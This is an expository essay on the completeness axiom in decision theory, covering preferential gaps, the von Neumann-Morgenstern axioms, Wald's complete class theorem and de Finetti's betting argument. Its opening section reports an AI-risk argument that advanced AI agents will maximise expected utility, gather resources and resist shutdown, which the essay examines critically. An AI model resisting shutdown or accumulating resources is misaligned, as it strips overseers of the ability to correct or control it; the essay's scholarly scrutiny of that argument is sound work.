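# The completeness axiom in dominance arguments for Bayesian rationality

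## Preferences, gaps and what it means to be dominated

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a number, called a utility, to each outcome. It then ranks its options by expected utility, the average of the utilities an option might yield, weighted by their probabilities. A Bayesian agent ranks all its options this way, using one probability function and one utility function. Hardly anybody does this exactly. Some decision theorists and writers on artificial intelligence have claimed that an agent who is not Bayesian will in some situation choose a dominated option, meaning one that is worse by the agent's own standards than another it could have chosen.

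It would be a remarkable result if non-Bayesian agents chose dominated options, because this would show that they are irrational without any appeal to what they ought to want. But arguments for this result usually assume completeness, which means that for every two options, the agent holds at least one to be at least as good as the other. If the arguments need this assumption, they show only that non-Bayesian agents who can already rank everything choose dominated options.

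The philosopher Elliott Thornley pressed this point in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), an essay on how writers about AI risk use the claim. As he describes their argument, it starts from supposed theorems that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The writers assume that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies, conclude that these agents will be expected utility maximisers, and predict that they will gather resources and resist shutdown. Thornley examined the theorems cited for the first step and found none with that content. A commenter fairly objected that an English summary of a theorem always omits some premises, but agreed that it should mention a premise that limits where the conclusion applies. Completeness is such a premise. A follow-up essay, *Let's look for coherence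 theorems*, states the disputed claim as the view that maximising expected utility is the only undominated way to play a game, and aims to prove it false in general.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

The theory starts from one relation, weak preference. X ≿ Y means that the agent holds X to be at least as good as Y. For any two options, the relation may hold or fail in each direction, so there are four cases.

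| | Y ≿ X holds | Y ≿ X fails |
|---|---|---|
| X ≿ Y holds | indifference: X ~ Y | strict preference for X: X ≻ Y |
| X ≿ Y fails | strict preference for Y: Y ≻ X | preferential gap: X ∥ Y |

Completeness is the axiom that nothing ever falls in the bottom right-hand corner.

Indifference and a preferential gap are easy to confuse, because in both cases the agent has no strict preference and may toss a coin. Slightly improving one option distinguishes them. An indifferent agent will then prefer the improved option, while an agent with a preferential gap may still have no preference. In Thornley's example, a woman has no strict preference between a Fabergé egg (A) and a long-lost wedding album (B). She prefers the egg with a dollar added (A+) to the egg alone, but it would be odd if the dollar made her prefer the egg to the album. Adding the dollar to the album instead (B+) may not make her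 prefer it to the egg either. By contrast, if she were indifferent between two pots that each held ten dollar bills, an eleventh bill in either pot would make her prefer that pot.

Decision theorists call A+ a sweetening of A, and a slightly worsened version, A−, a souring. The test depends on transitivity, the principle that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Suppose the woman were indifferent between the egg and the album. Then A+ ≿ A and A ≿ B, so A+ ≿ B. If B ≿ A+ were also true, then A ≿ B and B ≿ A+ would imply A ≿ A+, which contradicts her strict preference for the extra dollar. So A+ ≻ B. An agent with transitive preferences who is indifferent between two options must therefore prefer a sweetened version of either one to the other, however small the sweetening. If she still has no preference after one option is sweetened, her original lack of preference was a gap.

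The test is conclusive only if the dollar doesn't tip the choice. If it does, she may have been indifferent, or she may have had a gap narrower than a dollar. A large enough sum added to the egg would presumably decide the matter. That is compatible with a gap, which need only be insensitive to some sweetenings and sourings.

Completeness is not trivially true just because an agent who faces two options has to take one of them, though people commonly think it is. They reason that someone who always takes X prefers X, someone who always takes Y prefers Y, and someone who sometimes takes each is indifferent. The last step is mistaken, because a person with a gap may also take the egg on one occasion and the album on another. Counting every absence of strict preference as indifference does not help either. The woman would then be indifferent between A+ and B, and between B and A, while strictly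 preferring A+ to A. Her preferences would be complete but would violate another axiom, transitivity.

How demanding completeness is also depends on what counts as a preference. In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) define a preference as an intuitive attraction to one option, or an equal attraction to both, that is stable over a reasonable period and under irrelevant changes of context. On that definition, completeness is an empirical hypothesis, and people might violate it even if they choose promptly when forced to.

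### The four axioms

The best-known route from preferences to expected utility is a theorem of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes; a sure thing is a lottery with one possible outcome. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. In the version that Thornley gives, the axioms are these:

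1. Completeness: for all lotteries X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. The agent holds at least one of any two lotteries to be at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Rankings carry over along a chain.
3. Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every lottery Z and every p with 0 < p < 1. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.
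4. Continuity: if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. No lottery is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some real-valued function u on outcomes represents them, in the following sense. Let p_X(o) be the probability of outcome o in lottery X. Then

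X ≿ Y if and only if Σ p_X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o)·u(o),

where the sums run over all outcomes. Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who defends the axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), defines expected utility theory by this condition.

The half of the theorem that matters for completeness derives the axioms from the utility function, and for this axiom the proof takes one line. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as great as the other, so if expected utilities match an agent's weak preferences exactly, any two lotteries must be comparable as well. A single gap, such as one between one egg and one album, therefore rules out the representation, however sensible the agent's other preferences are. The other three axioms do not rule out gaps, since an example below satisfies all three and has them.

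Dominance is not part of the theorem. An agent who violates an axiom lacks a utility function of the required kind, but the theorem does not establish whether the agent loses anything as a result. The same is true of the later theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Cailloux and Destercke point out that Savage's first postulate already requires every pair of acts to be comparable.

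### Three things called dominance

Connecting the axioms to a loss therefore requires an argument about dominance, a word writers use for several things. Thornley groups dominated strategies with exploitation, money-pumping and shooting oneself in the foot, because in each case the agent ends up worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. This grouping is harmless for his purposes, but it is too coarse for finding the step where an argument relies on completeness, because the cases involve different kinds of comparison.

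One option statewise dominates another if its result is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. For example, a ticket that pays $10 if a coin lands heads and $5 if it lands tails statewise dominates a ticket that pays $10 on heads and $4 on tails. This comparison doesn't require a probability for heads. An option is admissible if no available option statewise dominates it. The complete class theorem, a result from mathematical statistics, links admissibility to maximising expected utility.

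A set of bets can guarantee a loss even if each bet could win on its own. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book. Suppose a man will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay exactly $1 whether or not it rains, so he is certain to lose 20 cents. Buying both is statewise worse than buying nothing, but the fault is in his degrees of belief in rain and no rain, which add up to more than 100%. Thornley stresses that Dutch book arguments constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The man's degrees of belief could be coherent even if he had no ranking of eggs and albums.

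A plan, or sequence of choices, is dominated if the agent strictly prefers the result of another plan available to it. Suppose a traveller pays $5 to exchange her train ticket for a bus ticket, then another $5 to change back. She ends up with her original ticket and $10 less. The example involves no uncertainty, and neither exchange need look foolish by itself. If she knew from the start which exchanges the clerk would offer, the case has the structure of a money pump, in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson requires this foreknowledge because losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality.

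Whether a plan is dominated in this last sense depends on the agent's strict preferences. If a woman has a gap between the album and the egg, she can end up with the album when she could have had the egg without having carried out a dominated plan. But she has carried one out if she ends up with the egg minus a dollar when she could have had the egg. The fewer strict preferences an agent has, the fewer plans are dominated for it, and an agent with no strict preferences could never carry out a dominated plan. Avoiding dominated plans is therefore easier for some agents than for others, so the fact that an agent avoids them is poor evidence that it can rank everything.

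### Choosing when some options are incomparable

An agent with gaps in their preferences still needs a rule for choosing. The usual rule, which Gustafsson calls the Maximization Rule, permits any maximal option, that is, any available option to which the agent strictly prefers no other available option. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, all the maximal options are equally good, and the rule amounts to picking a best one. If the preferences have gaps, the rule can also permit options between which the agent is not indifferent. For example, if the woman can choose the egg, the egg with a dollar or the album, she may take either of the last two, but not the egg alone, because she strictly prefers the egg with the dollar.

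Preference gaps do not leave an agent without a permissible choice. On a finite menu, an agent whose strict preferences contain no cycle always has at least one maximal option, however many gaps it has. Cyclic preferences can leave it with none. If an agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, none of the three is maximal, because each is worse than one of the others.

One possible source of preference gaps is belief. Sometimes the evidence does not single out one probability for an event, and a set of probability functions represents the agent's beliefs better than any single function. A common way to choose with such a set is the unanimity rule, by which the agent strictly prefers X to Y only if X has the higher expected utility under every function in the set. If two options have equal expected utility under every function, the agent is indifferent between them.

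Cailloux and Destercke illustrate the rule with a person who must choose between a certain encumbrance and the risk of getting wet. Suppose the encumbrance is an umbrella, and carrying it has utility 1 whatever the weather. Going without it has utility 3 if the day is dry and 0 if it is wet, so the two options have equal expected utility when the probability of a dry day is 1/3. Now suppose the person's set contains two probabilities for a dry day, 0.2 and 0.5.

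| Option | Utility if dry | Utility if wet | Expected utility at 0.2 | Expected utility at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No umbrella | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Hat | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 1.1 |

The umbrella is better than going without at a probability of 0.2 and worse at 0.5, so there is a gap between the two options. This gap behaves just like the one between the egg and the album. It remains if the umbrella's utility rises to 1.1, because the umbrella is still worse at 0.5, but it closes at 1.6, when the umbrella is better at both probabilities. If the set contained only one probability, the rule would reduce to ordinary expected utility and there would be no gap.

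The hat is maximal because neither of the other two options beats it under both probabilities. Oddly, though, it is not the best of the three under either probability, or under any in between. The philosopher Isaac Levi recommended a stricter rule, which excludes the hat because it permits only options that are best under at least one probability in the set. One reason to exclude the hat is that the person may be able to toss a fair coin between taking the umbrella and going without. The toss has an expected utility of 2 on a dry day and 0.5 on a wet one, which is better than the hat in both states. Whether an option is dominated can therefore depend on whether the agent is free to randomise.

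Gaps can also come from a person's values. The woman with the egg and the album might have two utility functions, one that ranks the egg well ahead and one that ranks the album well ahead, so that an extra dollar would change neither ranking. If the set of utility functions is finite, preferences under the unanimity rule are transitive and satisfy independence and continuity. But they are incomplete if two of the functions rank two lotteries in opposite orders, so completeness does not follow from the other axioms.

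Dropping completeness from a system of axioms also produces such sets. Robert Nau dropped it from Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann's standard axioms for choice under uncertainty. Instead of a single probability and a single utility function, he obtained a convex set of expected utilities (a set that contains every weighted average of its members), in which the utility of an outcome may vary with the state of the world. To represent preferences using only pairs of one probability and one utility function, he had to strengthen another axiom. The unanimity rule therefore has its own axiomatic foundations, although the mathematics is less tidy than in the complete case.

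### Early doubts about the axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern never had much confidence in completeness. They introduced it by asking readers to accept "for the moment" a picture of an individual with a clear intuition of preference between any two imagined events. In the 1953 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, they called it "very dubious" whether an idealisation of reality that treats the postulate as valid was appropriate or even convenient (quoted by Cailloux and Destercke). This doubt is compatible with the view that a perfectly rational agent would have complete preferences and that real people fall short.

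In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. He thought all the axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of real life, but found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". He argued that a person may feel unable to decide honestly about a situation she will never face, and that some choices are too complex for intuition. In one of his examples, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and has the opposite preference when the odds are reversed, but is unwilling to name the exact odds at which she would be indifferent. Aumann asked whether it is rational to force a decision in such cases.

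Aumann also showed how much of the theory survives without completeness. Under the other assumptions, there is still a utility function u that obeys the expected utility formula, but it represents preferences in one direction only: if X ≻ Y then u(X) > u(Y), but u(X) > u(Y) no longer implies X ≻ Y. Many different functions fit the same preferences. One may place cocoa above an even lottery of coffee and tea and another may place it below, though the drinker has no preference either way. A dominance argument would answer Aumann's question if it showed that a drinker who leaves the ratio open will end up with less of something she wants, and that she could avoid this loss only by settling on a number.

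## The complete class theorem and the numbers it starts from

The complete class theorem is about dominance, unlike the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), the statistician Abraham Wald showed that under weak conditions a statistician who considers only Bayesian policies gives up nothing in any state of the world. He presented a general theory in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Wald called a class of policies complete if every policy outside it is statewise worse than some policy inside it, a usage unrelated to the completeness axiom.

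### Policies as lists of payoffs

One of Wald's examples amounts to a guessing game with a bent coin. The coin's probability of landing heads is either 1/3 or 2/3. A player watches two tosses and guesses which it is, scoring 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. A policy specifies a guess for each possible result of the two tosses. Its expected score depends on the coin's actual probability of heads.

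| Policy | Expected score if heads has chance 1/3 | Expected score if heads has chance 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Guess 2/3 only after two heads | 8/9 | 4/9 |
| Guess 2/3 after at least one head | 4/9 | 8/9 |
| Ignore the tosses and guess at random | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The player can work out every row without assigning a probability to either kind of coin. She can also see that the last policy is bad, because her expected score would be 2/3 in both columns if she went by the majority of the two tosses and guessed at random only after one head and one tail.

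In general, if there are n states, a policy δ corresponds to a list of n payoffs, u₁(δ), …, uₙ(δ), where uᵢ(δ) is the expected utility of following δ if state i is actual. Wald worked with losses, where lower is better, but changing the sign doesn't affect the argument.

If there are finitely many states and final decisions, and the agent can randomise, the theorem implies that every admissible policy maximises expected utility among the available policies under some prior (an assignment of probabilities to the states). In symbols, for each admissible policy δ there are non-negative numbers π₁, …, πₙ that sum to 1, such that δ maximises Σ πᵢuᵢ(δ).

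### The proof

The proof is geometric. The steps below are close to the short version in *Complete Class*, a post by abramdemski (2018) on the forum LessWrong.

1. Treat each policy's list of payoffs as a point in n-dimensional space. Let R be the set of all the points that the agent can reach.
2. R is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If the agent can reach x and y, she can toss a coin that selects the first policy with probability α and the second otherwise, and her expected payoffs are then αx + (1 − α)y.
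3. Take an admissible policy with list x. Let Q be the set of all lists that are higher than x in every state, whether or not the agent can reach them. Q is convex as well, and it has no point in common with R, because any policy whose list lay in both would dominate x.
4. Between two convex sets with no common point there is always a hyperplane, which in two dimensions is a straight line and in three a flat plane. In numbers, there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, not all zero, such that Σ wᵢqᵢ ≥ Σ wᵢrᵢ for every list q in Q and every list r in R.
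5. None of the weights is negative. If wᵢ were negative, raising qᵢ would keep q inside Q and push the left-hand side below any limit.
6. Q contains lists as close to x as one likes, so Σ wᵢxᵢ ≥ Σ wᵢrᵢ for every r in R. The hyperplane therefore touches R at x, and mathematicians say that it supports R there.
7. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. The results are not negative and add up to 1, so they have the form of a prior, and x has the highest expected utility under it.

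In the game with the bent coin, the supporting line at (2/3, 2/3) passes through (8/9, 4/9) and (4/9, 8/9). Its weights are equal, so the policy at (2/3, 2/3) is optimal for a player who thinks the two kinds of coin are equally likely.

The theorem fails without step 2. Suppose there are two states and three policies, with payoffs (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the first state has probability p, the first two policies have expected utilities of 10p and 10(1 − p), and at least one of these is 5 or more. The third policy has an expected utility of 4 whatever p is, so it is optimal for no prior. An agent with a fair coin can toss it to choose between the first two policies, which gives expected payoffs of (5, 5) and makes the third policy inadmissible. Without the coin, the third policy would be admissible, because neither of the others dominates it, but it would still be optimal for no prior.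 The same was true of the hat in the earlier umbrella example.

If the third policy is instead (6, 6), the coin toss no longer beats it. It is optimal whenever 6 is at least both 10p and 10(1 − p), that is, for every p from 0.4 to 0.6. In the diagram, (6, 6) is a corner of R, and many lines touch R there. An observer who sees the agent choose (6, 6) therefore learns only that the choice fits some probability in this range.

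### The converse, and priors with zeros

The proof of the converse needs no geometry. Suppose a policy maximises expected utility for a prior that gives every state positive probability, and another policy dominates it. The other policy's payoff is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. Since that state has positive probability, the other policy has higher expected utility, which contradicts the assumption that the first policy maximises it. So the first policy is admissible.

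The prior has to give every state positive probability, because a Bayesian agent who is certain of one state has no reason to care about her payoffs in the others and may choose a dominated policy. Suppose she gives the first of two states probability 1 and can choose (10, 0) or (10, 5). Both policies have an expected utility of 10, so she may choose (10, 0), though (10, 5) dominates it.

*There are no coherence theorems* combines the two halves, stating that a policy is admissible if and only if it is optimal for some prior that is positive everywhere. This is correct if the agent randomises over finitely many policies, because R then has flat faces and finitely many corners, and every admissible list has a supporting hyperplane with positive weights. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, dealt with the finite case, where the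 minimal complete class is the class of admissible policies.

The combined statement can fail when there are infinitely many options, as jessicata pointed out in a comment on abramdemski's post. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability q that a coin will land heads, and loses (1 − q)² if it does and q² if it doesn't. Announcing 0 is admissible, because every other announcement loses more on tails. But a forecaster who gives heads any positive probability does best by announcing that probability, not 0. The objection persuaded abramdemski, who corrected his theorem. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) repairs the statement differently, by allowing probabilities to be infinitesimal, that is, positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

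Wald's general theorem also has conditions that a finite problem satisfies automatically. Losses must be bounded, and the possible decisions must form a compact set, which roughly means that they cannot extend to infinity or approach a limit that is not itself a possible decision. The second condition fails when estimating an unknown average with a squared-error penalty if any real number may be the answer. Wald did not think this was a serious problem in practice, since a statistician can usually name a finite interval that contains the true value.

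These conditions are technical, and none of them is the completeness axiom. Completeness comes in earlier, with the payoffs themselves.

### Where completeness enters

The proof compares policies only by dominance, which, as Wald wrote, gives only a "partial ordering" of them. Dominance doesn't rank (10, 0) against (0, 10), and it still doesn't if the first policy improves to (11, 0). By the test of sweetening, this is a gap in preference rather than indifference. The theorem therefore applies to an agent who has no preference between two policies unless one dominates the other, even though her preferences over policies are far from complete.

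Within a single state, however, each policy has one number, and any two numbers are comparable. These numbers are expected utilities, because a policy may depend on random observations and on the toss of a coin. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the agent has such utilities only if her preferences within the state satisfy all four of their axioms. One of these is completeness, which requires her to rank all the outcomes she might get in that state and all the lotteries over them. Assigning utilities such as 10, 0 or 4 therefore assumes completeness within each state before the proof begins.

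In his book, Wald first assumes only that, in a given state, the statistician prefers one of two decisions, prefers the other, or prefers neither. Preferring neither can mean that the statistician is indifferent or that he can't compare the decisions, so Wald has not yet assumed completeness. A few pages later he takes as given a loss function, which assigns a number to every combination of state and decision, and defines the preferable decision as the one with the smaller loss. From then on, a statistician who prefers neither decision must be indifferent between them.

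He conceded that such a function may be difficult to find, especially when the decision is whether to accept or reject a scientific hypothesis. In that case he recommended a loss of 0 for every correct decision and 1 for every wrong one. This produces a complete ranking only because it treats all errors as equally bad. If a scientist is unsure how two errors compare, she has no more reason to call them equal than to give them any other ratio.

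Wald's theory needs a common scale for combining losses with the cost of observations, as well as within the loss function itself. He defined the risk of a policy as its expected loss plus the expected cost of making observations. A factory inspector who uses the theory must therefore be able to add the hours she spends on testing to the harm that a bad batch would do.

Wald also considered errors of completely different kinds, such as one that may kill people and another that costs money. In such cases, he allowed the statistician to limit the probability of one kind of error and apply the theory to the remaining policies. If one error can occur only when the hypothesis is true and the other only when it is false, she can tell which policies are dominated without comparing the errors, because they never occur in the same state. But if one decision can both kill people and cost money in the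 same state, she needs an exchange rate between lives and money to give it a single loss.

Thornley objects that the theorem starts by assuming complete and transitive preferences "over actions in sets of circumstances". Wald's conditions do require this if a set of circumstances is a single state. If anything, the objection understates what they require, since expected utilities within a state also require independence and continuity. But the theorem also covers some agents with incomplete preferences over policies. Someone who knows exactly how much she values every outcome, and has gaps only because she doesn't know how likely the states are, satisfies Wald's conditions. The woman with a gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album doesn't, because no single number represents the value of either.

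A later attempt to weaken the assumptions kept completeness. abramdemski objected that a foundation for decision theory should not start by assuming that the agent has probabilistic beliefs. As a first step, he replaced the numerical losses with a ranking of actions within each state, and derived the numbers by applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem within each state. He then sketched how to do without two of their axioms. If the description of the state includes the coin tosses, he argued, any violation of independence allows a statewise improvement. Continuity can also be dropped if utilities may be infinite. It is hard to see how this method could drop completeness, since it needs a ranking within each state to derive the numbers.

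### Several utilities in each state

However, the proof also works when a policy has several payoffs in each state. Suppose the agent cares about k things and has no exchange rate between them. A policy δ then has k payoffs in state i, uᵢ₁(δ), …, uᵢₖ(δ), and its list has n × k entries instead of n. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good in every entry and better in at least one. Tossing a coin between two policies still averages their lists, so R is still convex and the remaining steps are unchanged.

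The conclusion is different, though, because there is now a weight for each pair of a state and a utility. An admissible policy maximises Σ wᵢⱼuᵢⱼ(δ), where the sum runs over all such pairs. To turn this into something that looks Bayesian, let πᵢ be the sum of the weights that belong to state i, and wherever πᵢ is positive, let

vᵢ(δ) = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ / πᵢ)·uᵢⱼ(δ).

Then the policy maximises Σ πᵢvᵢ(δ), which is expected utility with the prior π and the utility functions v₁, …, vₙ. Any single undominated policy therefore has some Bayesian rationale, even if the agent began with no exchange rate. But the exchange rate in this rationale may vary between states.

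Suppose the woman with the egg and the album has two utility functions, with these values:

| | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| Egg (A) | 10 | 0 |
| Egg with a dollar added (A+) | 11 | 1 |
| Album (B) | 0 | 10 |

A relative will offer her a choice between the egg and the album. In one state of the world the egg comes with a dollar, so she chooses between A+ and B. In the other it doesn't, so she chooses between A and B. She has no idea which state it will be. Her policy is to take the album if the egg comes with a dollar, and the egg if it doesn't. No other policy dominates hers, even one that uses a coin flip, though hers looks perverse. Any change to her choice in the first state is worse by the second utility, and any change in the second state is worse by the first.

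As the theorem requires, some weights make her policy optimal. One solution is to give the two states equal probability and to count only the second utility in the first state and only the first utility in the second. A fixed exchange rate between the utilities can fit both choices only if one of the states has probability zero, in which case any choice in that state would be optimal. If w is the weight on the first utility and 1 − w the weight on the second, choosing the album over A+ in the first state requires 10(1 − w) ≥ 11w + (1 − w), so w is at most 0.45. Choosing the egg over the album in the second state requires w to be at least 0.5.

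The same freedom exists between separate decisions, because the theorem applies to one decision problem at a time and each application may produce new weights. An agent who never chooses a dominated policy may therefore need one prior and exchange rate to rationalise what she does on Monday and different ones for Tuesday. Such an agent falls well short of being Bayesian. Calling some of these weights a "prior" is also misleading, since they can change without any change in what the agent believes.

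### What the weights measure

Even with a single utility, the weights are not simply degrees of belief. Doubling the first-state payoffs in the menu (10, 0), (0, 10), (6, 6) gives (20, 0), (0, 10), (12, 6). This doesn't change the order of the payoffs within either state, so dominance is unaffected and the same policies are admissible. But the third policy is now optimal when the first state has a probability between 0.25 and 3/7, rather than between 0.4 and 0.6.

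The reason is that each weight is a product of a probability and a scale. If the scale in one state doubles, half the former weight, relative to the other state, supports the same choice. Wald's treatment of two rival hypotheses shows this clearly. Let ξ₁ and ξ₂ be their prior probabilities, L₁ the loss from rejecting the first hypothesis when it is true, and L₂ the corresponding loss for the second. A Bayesian statistician accepts the second hypothesis if the data are more than h times as probable under it as under the first, where

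h = ξ₁L₁ / ξ₂L₂.

Someone who watches her work can discover her threshold h. But a threshold of 4 might mean that she thinks the first hypothesis is four times as likely as the second, or that she thinks they are equally likely and considers one error four times as bad.

Separating belief from value requires that the agent be able to compare a gain in one state with a gain in another. The usual assumption is that an outcome has the same utility in every state, which puts the columns for all the states on one scale. This may well be reasonable for sums of money, but it is less so for an umbrella, which is more useful in the rain. The assumption has to be added to the theorem, because dominance requires comparisons only within a column and so does not determine how the columns compare.

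### Wald's own rule

Wald didn't think his theorem showed that statisticians have priors. He wrote that in many problems we can't assume a prior exists, and that even when it does, the experimenter usually doesn't know it. He discussed Bayesian policies mainly because he used them in his proofs. When no prior was available, he thought it generally reasonable to follow the minimax rule, which selects the policy with the smallest maximum loss, or equivalently the highest worst-case payoff.

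This rule assigns one number to each policy, so its ranking of policies is complete, but the ranking is not Bayesian. The policies (10, 0) and (0, 10) both have a worst payoff of 0, while a fair coin toss between them has an expected payoff of 5 in either state, so the rule ranks the toss strictly above both policies. No expected utility maximiser has that preference, because a mixture's expected utility never exceeds that of its better component.

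A Bayesian could still make this choice, because at equal probabilities (10, 0), (0, 10) and the toss are all worth 5. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes more generally that someone who approaches decisions as Wald did may have preferences that conflict with expected utility theory, but always chooses as if she were maximising expected utility for some probabilities. This is true even of someone who follows the minimax rule.

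A small change to the menu shows why "as if" needs care. Suppose the first policy pays (20, 0) instead of (10, 0). Under the minimax rule, the agent now chooses it with probability 1/3 and (0, 10) with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 20/3 in either state. The only prior that makes this mixture optimal gives the first state probability 1/3, compared with 1/2 for the old menu. The prior changed because a payoff changed, even though the agent learned nothing about the states.

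The result also depends on being able to randomise. Without randomisation, the minimax rule applied to the menu (10, 0), (0, 10), (4, 4) selects (4, 4), which no Bayesian would choose.

### Coins and timing

Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, illustrate the role of the coin with a version of a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 49 white balls and 51 black ones. Another contains 100 balls, white or black, in unknown proportions. A person can bet on black from the unknown urn, on white from the unknown urn, or on white from the known urn, always for the same prize. Many people dislike unknown odds and might take the third bet. That bet has a 49% chance of winning, but whatever a person believes about the unknown urn, they must give at least one of the other bets a chance of 50% or more. Howard Raiffa observed in 1961 that tossing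 a fair coin to choose between the first two bets gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, however the unknown urn is filled. The example has the same structure as the menu with (4, 4), with urns in place of abstract states.

An ambiguity-averse person, meaning one who dislikes unknown odds, could reply that she has no coin or doesn't want to use one. Greinecker and Kuzmics show that timing often makes this reply unavailable in financial markets. In their simplest case, an asset will be worth either 1 or −1, and a risk-neutral trader can buy or sell up to one unit of it. She thinks the probability of the higher value may be anything from, say, 1/4 to 3/4, and judges each trade by whichever of these probabilities is worst for that trade. She neither buys nor sells at any price between −0.5 and 0.5.

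If she learns the price before she decides, her refusal to trade is undominated every time. A Bayesian who gives the higher value a probability of 0.4 might also refuse at a price of −0.2, and one who gives it a probability of 0.6 might refuse at a price of 0.2. The two refusals fit different probabilities, but she makes each one separately.

Now suppose she must leave an instruction before she knows the price, which will be −0.2 or 0.2 with equal chances, whatever the asset's final value. Refusing to trade at either price is now a dominated policy, because it yields nothing, while an instruction to buy at −0.2 and sell at 0.2 yields 0.2 on average whether the asset turns out to be worth 1 or −1. Such instructions are called limit orders. The trader does not need to flip a coin, because the price itself varies randomly. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a far more general result, in which the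 trader may also be unsure how prices are related to final values. They show that if a limit order does not maximise expected utility for any probabilities, some other single limit order is strictly better in every state.

Their assumptions put completeness in the same place as the analysis above. The trader's preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, including completeness, over options whose result doesn't depend on the state, and she must never choose an option that another dominates. Her preferences over the remaining options may be incomplete, as they are in a model by the economist Truman Bewley that the result explicitly covers. So the theorem allows gaps that come from belief, but not gaps in how she values outcomes.

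Timing can matter in the same way for gaps in values. Suppose the woman with the egg and the album learns that her relative will toss a fair coin to decide which choice to offer her. Her old policy, to take the album if the egg comes with a dollar and the egg otherwise, has an expected value of 5 by each of her utilities. The reverse policy, to take the egg and dollar in the first case and the album in the second, has an expected value of 5.5 by each. If she knows the odds and chooses a policy in advance, she can avoid a dominated one only by choosing as if she had one exchange rate for both cases. It can be any rate, including one she adopts for this occasion and never uses again.

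## Betting prices and accuracy scores as hidden completeness

The weights in the complete class theorem need not be anyone's degrees of belief. Two other arguments do concern degrees of belief, and conclude that they must obey the laws of probability. One starts from the prices at which a person will bet, and the other from the distance between her beliefs and the truth. Neither states completeness as a premise, but both begin by assigning her a number that she may not have if her preferences or beliefs are incomplete.

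### One price for buying and selling

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti identified a person's degree of belief in a proposition with her fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. As Wheeler explains in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, she names a price for each ticket, and an opponent then decides how many of each she must buy or sell at that price. If her price for ticket Xᵢ is μᵢ, her total gain is

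Σ cᵢ(Xᵢ − μᵢ),

where the opponent chooses the numbers cᵢ. A positive number means that she buys and a negative one that she sells. De Finetti proved that the opponent can make this sum negative in every state if and only if her prices violate the laws of probability.

The man who valued a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain at 60 cents each lost 20 cents by buying both. If he instead values them at 30 cents each, the opponent makes him sell both. He collects 60 cents and must pay out a dollar, so he loses 40 cents. The obligation to buy therefore rules out prices that add up to more than a dollar, and the obligation to sell rules out prices that add up to less. If he had to buy at 30 cents but did not have to sell, his prices would not expose him to a certain loss.

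De Finetti's argument needs the premise that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price is willing to sell it at that price, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* points out. This premise is completeness applied to bets. Suppose a woman can buy a ticket with payoff X at price α or do nothing. By completeness, she ranks buying at least as high as doing nothing, or doing nothing at least as high as buying. In the second case, add the gamble α − X to both options. Doing nothing becomes selling the ticket at α, and buying it becomes doing nothing. If the addition doesn't change her ranking, as it shouldn't if she values each extra cent equally, she ranks selling at least as high as doing nothing. At every price, she is then willing either to buy or to sell.

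Conversely, if for every gamble a person accepts it or its opposite, she can rank any two gambles. In Wheeler's formulation, she holds gamble f to be at least as good as gamble g exactly when she would accept f − g. Since g − f is the opposite of f − g, she must accept at least one of them.

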